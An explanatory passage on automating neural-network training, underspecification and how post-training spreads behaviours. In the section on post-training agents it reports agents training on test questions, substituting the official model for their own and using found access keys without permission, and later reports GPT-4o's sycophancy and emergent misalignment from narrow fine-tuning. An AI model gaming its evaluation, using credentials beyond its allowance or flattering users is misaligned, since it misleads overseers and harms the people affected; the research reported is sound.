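For these two, the researchers searched at three training horizons, with the learning rate reaching zero after 33%, 50% or 66% of each workload's maximum number of steps. At each horizon, they retrained the three best configurations with five random seeds and kept the one with the highest AlgoPerf score, which rewards a method for coming close to the fastest time on many workloads. They tuned AdamW and a variant, NadamW, in the same way with the same number of configurations, but also had to search for a learning rate for AdamW and NadamW.

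| Method | Horizon | Targets reached, out of 8 | AlgoPerf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 33% | 4 | 0.498 |
| NadamW | 66% | 5 | 0.480 |
| Prodigy | 66% | 5 | 0.477 |
| Mechanic | 33% | 4 | 0.469 |

The search helped a great deal. It raised Prodigy's translation score to between 28.8 and 30.1, depending on the horizon, though this still missed the target. Prodigy and Mechanic didn't clearly beat NadamW, and AdamW had the highest score. Prodigy and Mechanic gained no visible advantage from having one fewer setting to find, although the same 200 trials should have covered their other settings more thoroughly.

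The researchers also chose and tested the settings on the same eight workloads, so the settings from all four methods in the table might do worse on a new workload.

Someone still had to choose the training horizon, and the results depended heavily on it. AlgoPerf's time limits gave Kasimbeg and colleagues a sensible starting point, but an engineer with a new problem has no such limit. Schedule-Free Adam avoids this choice because it doesn't lower the learning rate as training proceeds. It won the AlgoPerf competition for methods that need no tuning on individual workloads, reaching seven of the eight targets. Kasimbeg and colleagues estimate its score at 0.860, against 0.478 for AdamW in the same comparison.

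That comparison is approximate, because Schedule-Free Adam's times come from the competition, which used different hardware. The gap is large enough to suggest that removing the schedule may be at least as useful as removing the learning rate. Even then, somebody has to design the network and choose the data before the method can train it.

### Agents that tune training code

AI agents can try a wider range of changes, because they can edit the training program itself. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew wide attention with autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model by 11%.

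The setup was deliberately simple, with only 630 lines of code for the whole model and training process. The agent edited one file to improve one score, and each experiment had a fixed time limit. Karpathy wrote the instructions for what the agent should do and what it should leave alone.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the design and tuning of networks. He replied that one branch of it, the automatic search for network designs, was "totally useless by comparison". In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared agents with older search programs on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours on one GPU, with five minutes per trial, and repeated every search with three seeds.

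The older programs could adjust 14 settings. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, favours values that are more common among good trials than among bad ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the better results. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of new text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

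| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

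The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings, because it soon tried only a narrow range of values. It did much better when it could edit the code. Opus 4.6 did about as well as TPE; their results differed by 0.0002, far less than the variation between seeds. The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model receives the proposal and the state of the search and can substitute its own settings.

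These results support the critics where a good list of settings already exists, but an agent that edits code doesn't need such a list. Ferreira and colleagues also had an unusually convenient one. Their program could extract the 14 settings automatically only because Karpathy had written them as named constants, and the researchers set the ranges by hand. Their comparison dates from early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

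Ning, Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (May 2026). They gave groups of agents three training programs to improve. Each agent specialised in one area, such as the data or the optimiser, and could see a record of what the others had tried. No human chose experiments or repaired failures once a run had started.

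| Task | Main limit | Trials | Start | Best | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (bits per byte) | 16-megabyte file, ten minutes on eight GPUs | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 (average test score) | fixed training time | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (training time in seconds) | accuracy of at least 96% | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 | 4.59% |

The agents kept only 45 of the 1,197 trials as improvements. Another 592 ran properly but didn't help, and the other 560 crashed or broke one of the limits. Such failures sometimes led to improvements. In Parameter Golf, one promising change made the file 2,056 bytes too large, and a later trial made room for it. In the CIFAR-10 task, a fast program narrowly missed the required accuracy, and a later trial fixed this by changing how the learning rate rose at the start.

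Much of the large gain on NanoChat-D12 came from training on more data within the time limit. An agent noticed that part of the model was using slow code and replaced it, and later trials used the time saved to raise the ratio of data to model size from 12 to 130. The discovery is useful, but the gain doesn't mean that the original settings were 38.7% worse than they could have been.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether the shared record mattered. Over 200 trials of Parameter Golf, agents with the record found 16 improvements and reached 1.0731, while agents without it found three and reached 1.0774. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the time limit for evaluation, compared with 19.0% with it. These were single runs, so the exact difference is uncertain, but remembering failures clearly prevented many wasted trials. The agents mostly combined known techniques, and none of them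 invented a new kind of network.

Agents can also search for better training data. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent spent a few hundred steps devising rules for selecting pre-training texts and tested each set on a small model. The best rules beat those designed by people and also worked on models of several other sizes. Such searches could be especially useful for mid-training, where Olmo 3's developers needed many experiments to find the right mixture of texts.

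### Agents that do post-training

Agents have more to decide in post-training, because they have to find or create the examples as well as choose the settings. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pre-trained model, one test on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on one GPU. The agents got no starting code, data or settings, but they could use the internet. The full benchmark combines four models with seven tests.

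In one run, an agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours to improve a model's programming ability. It began training the model on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. A time limit stopped the job after more than five hours, leaving the agent less than four. The agent switched to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file and then trained on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

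Models post-trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the whole benchmark, while the post-trained versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Without post-training, the models averaged 7.5%, but they reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

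Agents did better on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had trained its version for many uses, and the agent trained the model only for this test.

More recent agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November 2026 for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The version tuned by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version. It did better than the official version on calling functions, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%.

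Organising the work better can also raise the scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One keeps a tree of its attempts to improve the data and records the result of each. Another divides the job into explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

*Athanor* (2026) reports the closest match so far to a company's own post-training. Four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 on Qwen3-4B and produced one model for many kinds of task. It scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, against 66.5 for the official version, and 48.2 against 47.9 on held-out tests. These differences are small enough to treat as a tie. The agents used only public data, but stronger models had generated much of it, so the project benefited from other teams' earlier work.

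### What people still have to decide

Search programs need a list of settings and their ranges, and µP needs a small network that somebody has tuned. Optimisers that set their own learning rate still need someone to choose the network, the data and the measure of success. Agents leave fewer details to people, but Ning and colleagues still chose the starting programs, the files that agents could edit, the time limits and the division of work between specialists. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) sets agents nine goals for making language models more efficient, and changing the constraints and budgets also changed how much progress the agents made.

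The measure of success needs care because an agent can improve its score without doing the intended work. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded the official model instead of training their own. Others found access keys for paid services and used them without permission to generate data. Rank and colleagues had another language model check runs for misuse of test data or substituted models, and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score.

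Ning and colleagues kept their scoring programs outside the code that agents could edit, so an agent couldn't just print a better result. But the score can still leave out things people want. For example, an agent working only to raise test scores would have had no reason to fix the bug that kept SmolLM3 from speaking like a pirate. Ning and colleagues say their method is less suitable for questions a program cannot check.

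People also have to choose between conflicting goals. One combination of settings might give an error rate of 5% after ten hours of training, and another 6% after two hours. PriMO can search for combinations like these that no other combination beats on every goal. Which one people should choose depends on how much the network's users value a percentage point of accuracy.

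## Why do networks that fit the same examples answer new inputs differently?

Two networks with the same score can give different answers to untested inputs, because more than one rule usually fits a set of examples. Which rule a network follows depends on things such as its starting weights, its layout, the order of the examples and how its designers encode the inputs.

### Two rules for two examples

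Suppose a network learns to sort coloured shapes from two examples, a red circle labelled "yes" and a blue square labelled "no". The rules "yes to anything red" and "yes to any circle" both fit these examples, but they give different answers for a red square.

Let x₁ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let x₂ be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training pushes it towards +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Training stops when w₁ + w₂ = 1. In both examples x₁ equals x₂, so the delta rule changes the two weights by the same amount, and so training never changes w₁ − w₂, which is the output for the red square.

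The starting weights therefore determine the answer, as in the first section's worked example. Training from (0.3, −0.1) gives the red square an output of 0.4, a "yes", and training from (−0.1, 0.3) gives it −0.4, a "no".

The encoding can also determine the answer. Starting from zero, training ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the red square gets 0. If the designers instead record colour as +2 and −2, training from zero ends at (0.4, 0.2), and the red square gets 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Colour has more influence than shape here because larger inputs produce larger weight changes. A third example, a red square labelled "no", would make the network answer by shape, whatever the starting weights.

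Many different sets of weights pass the same tests but behave differently on other inputs, which researchers call underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treated it as a problem for the whole field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Psychologists and linguists had already spent decades arguing about a network in which the encoding and order of the examples largely determined the answers to new inputs.

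### The past-tense network

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but many of the most common, such as "go" and "come", are irregular. Young children often get these right at first, later say "comed", and eventually return to "came". Many researchers took these errors as evidence that children learn a rule and apply it too widely. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* presented a network that made similar errors even though nobody had written a rule into it.

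The network had a single layer of weights joining 460 input units to 460 output units. It took the sound of a verb as input and produced the sound of its past tense. The designers needed a code that could represent verbs of any length with the same 460 units. They began by splitting each word into triples, each containing a sound and its two neighbours. "Came" has three sounds and so gives three triples: start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end.

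With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, not counting those at the edges of words. A network with one input unit and one output unit for each triple would have needed about two billion weights. The designers therefore described each sound by a few rough features, such as whether it is a vowel and where in the mouth a speaker makes it, and assigned units to triples of features. For example, one unit switches on for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air, as in k–ay–m. Each triple of sounds switches on 16 units.

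Rumelhart and McClelland also blurred the code deliberately. Each word switched on many similar units as well as its own, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to others. More blurring helps generalisation but makes words harder to tell apart. They chose a probability of 0.9 for switching on each similar unit because they found that this kept the verbs distinct and still gave fairly rapid generalisation.

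Training used Rosenblatt's perceptron rule on one output unit at a time, and it introduced the verbs in two stages:

| Stage | Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 10 very common | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Second training | the same 10 and 410 less common | 336 | 84 | 190 |
| Test | 86 rarer | 72 | 14 | none |

The network therefore trained on 420 verbs. The chapter's summary gives the number as 460, which is the number of units in each layer.

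After the first ten passes, the network did well on the ten common verbs. When the other 410 were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped. For about 20 passes, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a network of eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to inspect. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

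They first trained this network 20 times on the exception and one regular pattern, after which each output unit was right almost 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. The 17 regular ones changed the weights that the exception also used, and after ten passes the network was swapping 7 with 8 in the exception too. Its answers to the exception began to improve only when it had almost stopped making errors on the regular patterns. After 500 passes, it got nearly everything right.

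### What it did with new verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland used 86 rarer verbs to test how the full network generalised. It switched more than 90% of the output units correctly, but a set of output units doesn't always spell out a word. A second program therefore searched for strings of sounds that matched the output and gave each one a strength between 0 and 1. The researchers counted any string with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response.

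The network gave only the correct past tense for 48 of the 72 new regular verbs. For another 12, it gave the correct past tense along with other responses. It gave only wrong responses for six verbs and no response for the remaining six, which included "jump" and "pump".

Some errors followed patterns in the training verbs. "Slip" became "slept", on the pattern of "sleep" and "slept" or "keep" and "kept". "Step" received a double ending, something like "stepted". Other errors were stranger. "Mail" produced "membled" as well as "mailed", and "squat" produced "squawked". Among the irregular verbs, "catch" became "catched", but "weep" produced both "weeped" and "wept", and "cling" both "clinged" and "clung".

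The network had also learned which of the three regular endings to use, and none of its responses used the wrong one. English adds a "t" sound in "walked", a "d" sound in "jogged" and an extra syllable in "sweated", depending on the last sound of the verb.

These numbers all come from one training run, which took 260 hours of computer time. Nobody could tell from it whether another run would have produced "membled".

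### What the designers had put in

In 1988, Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined the network in great detail and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted a new regular verb as a success only if the correct form was the sole response, so the network failed on 24 of the 72 verbs, or 33%. Rumelhart and McClelland had left out the six verbs with no response and accepted any verb whose responses included the correct form, which gave 60 successes out of 66. The stricter count of the same outputs seems better for judging whether the network had mastered the regular past tense, since an adult doesn't hesitate between "mailed" and "membled".

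Rumelhart and McClelland compared their network with children. In a 1958 experiment, children in kindergarten and first grade gave the regular past tense of made-up verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that the network had already been trained on its regular verbs at least 190 times and still fell short of an adult's command of the language.

They traced the failures to the network having no part that stands for "any stem". A rule such as "add d to the stem" applies to any stem, however unusual it sounds. The network instead has to rebuild the whole word from features that appeared in its training. If a new verb shares too few features with the training verbs, no response is much stronger than the others.

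The code for sounds caused further trouble. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples, so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although they sound alike. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to repeat it, because mapping the triple ABC to CBA takes the same weight changes as mapping it to ABC. Pinker and Prince point out that no language forms words by reversing existing words.

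Lachter and Bever made the related argument in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (1988) that the designers' choice of representation had supplied much of what the network appeared to discover. Pinker and Prince report two of their points. The first is that blurring the neighbours of each sound partly restored the single sound as a unit, which linguists already knew was useful for describing such patterns. The second is that the code had far more units for sounds at the edge of a word than for the same sounds in the middle.

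In the original design, Rumelhart and McClelland saved computation by keeping only 260 of the 1,000 possible feature triples inside a word, but they kept all 200 that included its beginning or end. The regular past tense changes only the end of a word, so the code was most detailed in one of the places where the network most needed detail.

Rumelhart and McClelland said they wanted a code that would "provide a natural basis for generalizations to emerge". The code didn't contain the past-tense rule. All the weights started at zero, and the network had to learn from the examples to link a final "t" or "d" with an extra syllable. But the code determined which verbs counted as similar, and so which new verbs would receive the endings the network had learned. In the example with the shapes, doubling the numbers for colour likewise determined which shapes counted as similar.

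The criticism is more damaging to the account of children's errors. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first set and 80% of the second, and the dip began exactly when the designers switched sets. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that the switch was justified because children learn the most common verbs first and then quickly meet many more, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. Regular verbs stayed close to half of each child's vocabulary throughout, with no jump before the errors began. The network's dip therefore came from a training schedule that didn't match the children's experience.

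### Better networks and unstable answers

Connectionists replied mainly by building other networks. Some added a hidden layer, trained the network by backpropagation, and varied the number of verbs in each class and how often each verb appeared, to see which mixtures produced which errors. In another exchange, a symbolic learning program seemed to generalise to unseen verbs much better than networks did. A critic then showed that the program had been compared with an unusually poor network, and built a network that outperformed the program.

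Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won. But they believed the network's core ideas had spread through the study of language, and that researchers now paid much more attention to the statistics of what people hear.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the past tense with a newer type of network, the encoder–decoder, which was developed for machine translation. One part reads the verb sound by sound and turns it into a list of numbers, and the other produces the past tense sound by sound. This keeps the sounds in order without triples or blurring, and the designers built in no knowledge of phonology. The network learned both regular and irregular verbs and generalised to verbs it had not been trained on. Its performance on irregular verbs also rose and fell during learning, somewhat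 as children's does. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that many, though not all, of Pinker and Prince's objections applied only to the older network.

They also claimed that their network handled made-up verbs much as people do. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked English speakers for the past tense of verbs such as "scride" and recorded how many chose "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". A good model of the speakers should give the highest probabilities to the forms they chose most often.

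Kirov and Cotterell's result came from one trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 networks with the same design and settings but different random seeds, ten on each of two lists of just over 4,000 verbs. All the networks came close to the best possible accuracy on the training verbs. On made-up verbs, they differed widely in how well their probabilities matched people's choices. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Kirov and Cotterell's published figures were near the top of these ranges.

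Part of this spread might have come from the measure, because the networks usually gave more than 98% of the probability to one answer, so tiny changes in the probabilities of the others could change the ranking. Corkery and colleagues therefore also counted how often a network's five most likely answers included every plausible past tense that Albright and Hayes had listed. This share also varied across networks, from 39% to 47% on one list and from 29% to 44% on the other.

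The networks agreed closely on the most likely answer for each made-up verb, which was usually the regular form, but seldom on the second most likely. This is because each verb in the training examples came with one correct past tense, so training rewarded the right first choice and gave no information about how to rank the alternatives. An engineer who wants a single answer would hardly notice the difference between these networks, but relying on one run could badly mislead a psychologist studying people's second choices.

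Corkery and colleagues then treated 50 networks as 50 speakers and pooled their answers, which removes much of the effect of any single random seed. The pooled answers still matched people's choices less well than an older rule-based model did, so unlucky seeds don't fully explain the poor match.

### One hundred networks with the same score

Networks can also differ in their first choices. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". Every run began with the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples, so the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

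The standard test contained 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data. The 100 networks scored almost the same on it, and on average, two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, to detect shortcuts, which are rules that work on most of the training data but aren't the ones the designers wanted. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This gives the right answer for many ordinary pairs but fails when the words change roles. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

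| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS sentences on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| The ones among them that swap subject and object | 0% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50% on HANS, so a score near zero means that a network followed the shortcut almost every time. The networks differed mainly on these sentences, and their results in the other five main categories of HANS were reasonably consistent.

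McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the examples equally well, and that the network's design does little to favor any one of them. Later work on the same 100 networks supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did relatively well on these sentences and those that failed badly lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of low loss, and a straight line from one basin to another passes through weights that fit the examples worse. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to move a network out of the shortcut's basin.

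McCoy and colleagues review earlier, smaller experiments with similar results. In one, 50 networks trained to replace symbols all scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on the harder test where their scores varied most, they ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. In another, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fitted two rules. In some types every copy followed the same rule, while in others some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other. A network's layout can therefore determine which rule it learns when the examples fit both, although that may be the wrong rule.

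### Whether size and broader data help

BERT is tiny by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that broad pre-training doesn't always prevent shortcuts. All 100 networks started from a model trained on a large body of text, in which the difference between subject and object constantly matters, and many still learned the shortcut.

A larger model doesn't always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

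Some of that variation came from the choice of test questions. Two networks that are equally good over all possible questions can score differently on a particular sample because they get different questions wrong. With this effect removed, the estimated standard deviation fell to 0.21 points for the smaller model but only to 2.08 for the larger, so the larger model's runs differed in quality while the smaller model's were almost equally good. The 15% of the smaller model's runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. This was one small task, and fine-tuning BERT was already known to be unstable on some datasets, so the result doesn't show that variation generally grows with size.

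More recent evidence suggests the opposite, at least for ordinary text. In Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of language models, only the larger ones came to agree more closely late in training. But McCoy's networks also agreed on ordinary sentences, so growing agreement on ordinary text doesn't rule out disagreement on unusual sentences.

Broader data helps most directly when it includes the cases on which the rules give different answers, as it did with the held-out levels in Lehmann's games. Adding more examples of the same kind may not help, because more red circles and blue squares would still not determine the answer for the red square.

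### Were the tests too few?

The 100 BERTs passed a test too narrow to distinguish them. Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers to only 1% of the standard examples. A network that always follows the shortcut loses at most one percentage point, which would fit within the range from 83.6% to 84.8%. A test ten times as long would measure that loss more precisely but wouldn't show its cause. HANS exposed the difference because its designers had guessed which shortcut to look for.

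An engineer could have used the swapped sentences to pick the best of the 100 networks, but even the best was right only 66% of the time on a question that any English speaker finds easy. To get a better network, she would have to change the examples, the layout or the training procedure.

Training examples don't determine the answers to inputs they leave out. A network generalises well to those inputs when its design favours the rule its designers want. In the symmetry task, for example, after training on 60 of the 64 rows, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the remaining four, and all 16 fit the examples. Yet the family-tree network got its four missing facts right, probably because it had too few hidden units to memorise each fact separately and had to use features that the facts shared.

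The variation between seeds shows that a particular combination of examples, layout and training procedure left some answers open, and that chance decided them. It doesn't show that networks can't be specified. Pinker and Prince's contrast with rules still matters, because writing "add d to the stem" settles the answer for every regular verb, including those nobody has thought of, while someone who trains a network has to find out, one kind of input at a time, what the examples left open.

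To help with that search, an engineer can train several networks from different seeds, run them all on unlabelled inputs and look for the ones they answer differently. Labelling these inputs and adding them to the training data gives the network information it lacked, as the red square did. But this method misses errors that all the networks share. In the standard test, all 100 BERTs gave the wrong answer to the same 526 examples. A few of these probably had wrong labels. In others, the second sentence used the same words as the first but in different roles. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the horses' names.

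## Why does training a language model to behave in one way change its behaviour in others?

A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training that changes its answers to some prompts can also change its answers to others. Post-training covers only a small sample of the situations a model will be used in, and its examples and scores don't specify how widely a trained habit should apply. Stylistic habits have spread this way, as have harmful and dishonest answers, and good behaviour can too.

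### From a written principle to a reward

Developers who train a model towards a described behaviour usually start with a text, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They then have to turn the text into examples and scores.

For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A language model combined these with twelve fields, such as health and law, and invented conversations that test each trait. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited, and asks whether it is real.

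Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should do. Here, the answer should clearly retract the claim, avoid invented citations, and separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis.

During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on how well each of the model's answers meets the rubric. In a simple version of the method, the change to a weight after one answer is

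Δw = η (r − r̄) · ∂(log p)/∂w

where η is the learning rate, r is the reward for this answer, r̄ is the average reward for answers to the same prompt, and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A better-than-average reward makes the answer more probable, and a worse one makes it less probable.

Because the reward is a single number, it reinforces everything in a good answer, including turns of phrase that had nothing to do with the score. Over many answers, most of these incidental effects cancel out, because the phrases appear in bad answers as often as in good ones. But a feature that appears more often in good answers than in bad ones keeps becoming more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

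People use their judgement at every stage, and at each one what they measure can differ from what they intend. The invented conversations may not resemble those that real users start, and answers that merely sound careful may score well on a rubric for truthfulness.

Commercial models are also trained on several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Developers choose the rewards and how much each one counts.

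### The GPT-4o update

The relative weight of the signals can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If it counts for 60%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, although neither signal has changed.

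Something similar probably happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

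Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. But the new reward had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so the A/B test was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

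OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a user's message, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so it did not cause the problem. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

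### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The habit grew over several models before anyone found its cause, whereas the GPT-4o problem became obvious within days.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

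The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

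The system prompt explained only some of this, because it asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins or other creatures. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the playful Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

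OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

A tiny network shows how a habit can spread beyond the prompts used to train it. Let one input be 1 for every prompt and another be 1 only for Nerdy prompts, and let the output be the tendency to mention goblins. Both weights start at zero, and training uses only Nerdy prompts, with a wanted output of 1. As in the example with the coloured shapes, the two weights change equally, and they end at 0.5. The output for a prompt without the Nerdy instructions is now also 0.5, up from 0. Adding ordinary prompts with a wanted output of 0 would move the weights to 0 and 1, which would confine the habit to Nerdy prompts. A language model is far more complicated, but something in its training must likewise confine a habit to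 certain prompts.

Reusing the model's answers as training data may have strengthened the habit. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model can be trained to imitate a phrase it was earlier rewarded for using. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

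OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used these words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it launched without the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

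OpenAI's account of the reward is convincing because its audit compared answers to the same problems. The role of reused answers is less certain, because OpenAI found the words in the data but doesn't report training a model without them to see how much difference they made.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A narrow change in training can have serious effects on unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

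Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two controls in that experiment. One set of examples paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it, even when the code was insecure, if the user had a good reason to want it.

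In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they made 6,000 requests with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour, and the correct ones didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

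The rate of misaligned answers varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was almost always coherent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on bad advice about cars, careers or education raised the rate from below 5% to above 40%. The rate also differed widely between test questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six fine-tuned models showed a significant effect, with a rate of 18%. The researchers think the ordinary chat data they added to the training suppressed the effect in the others.

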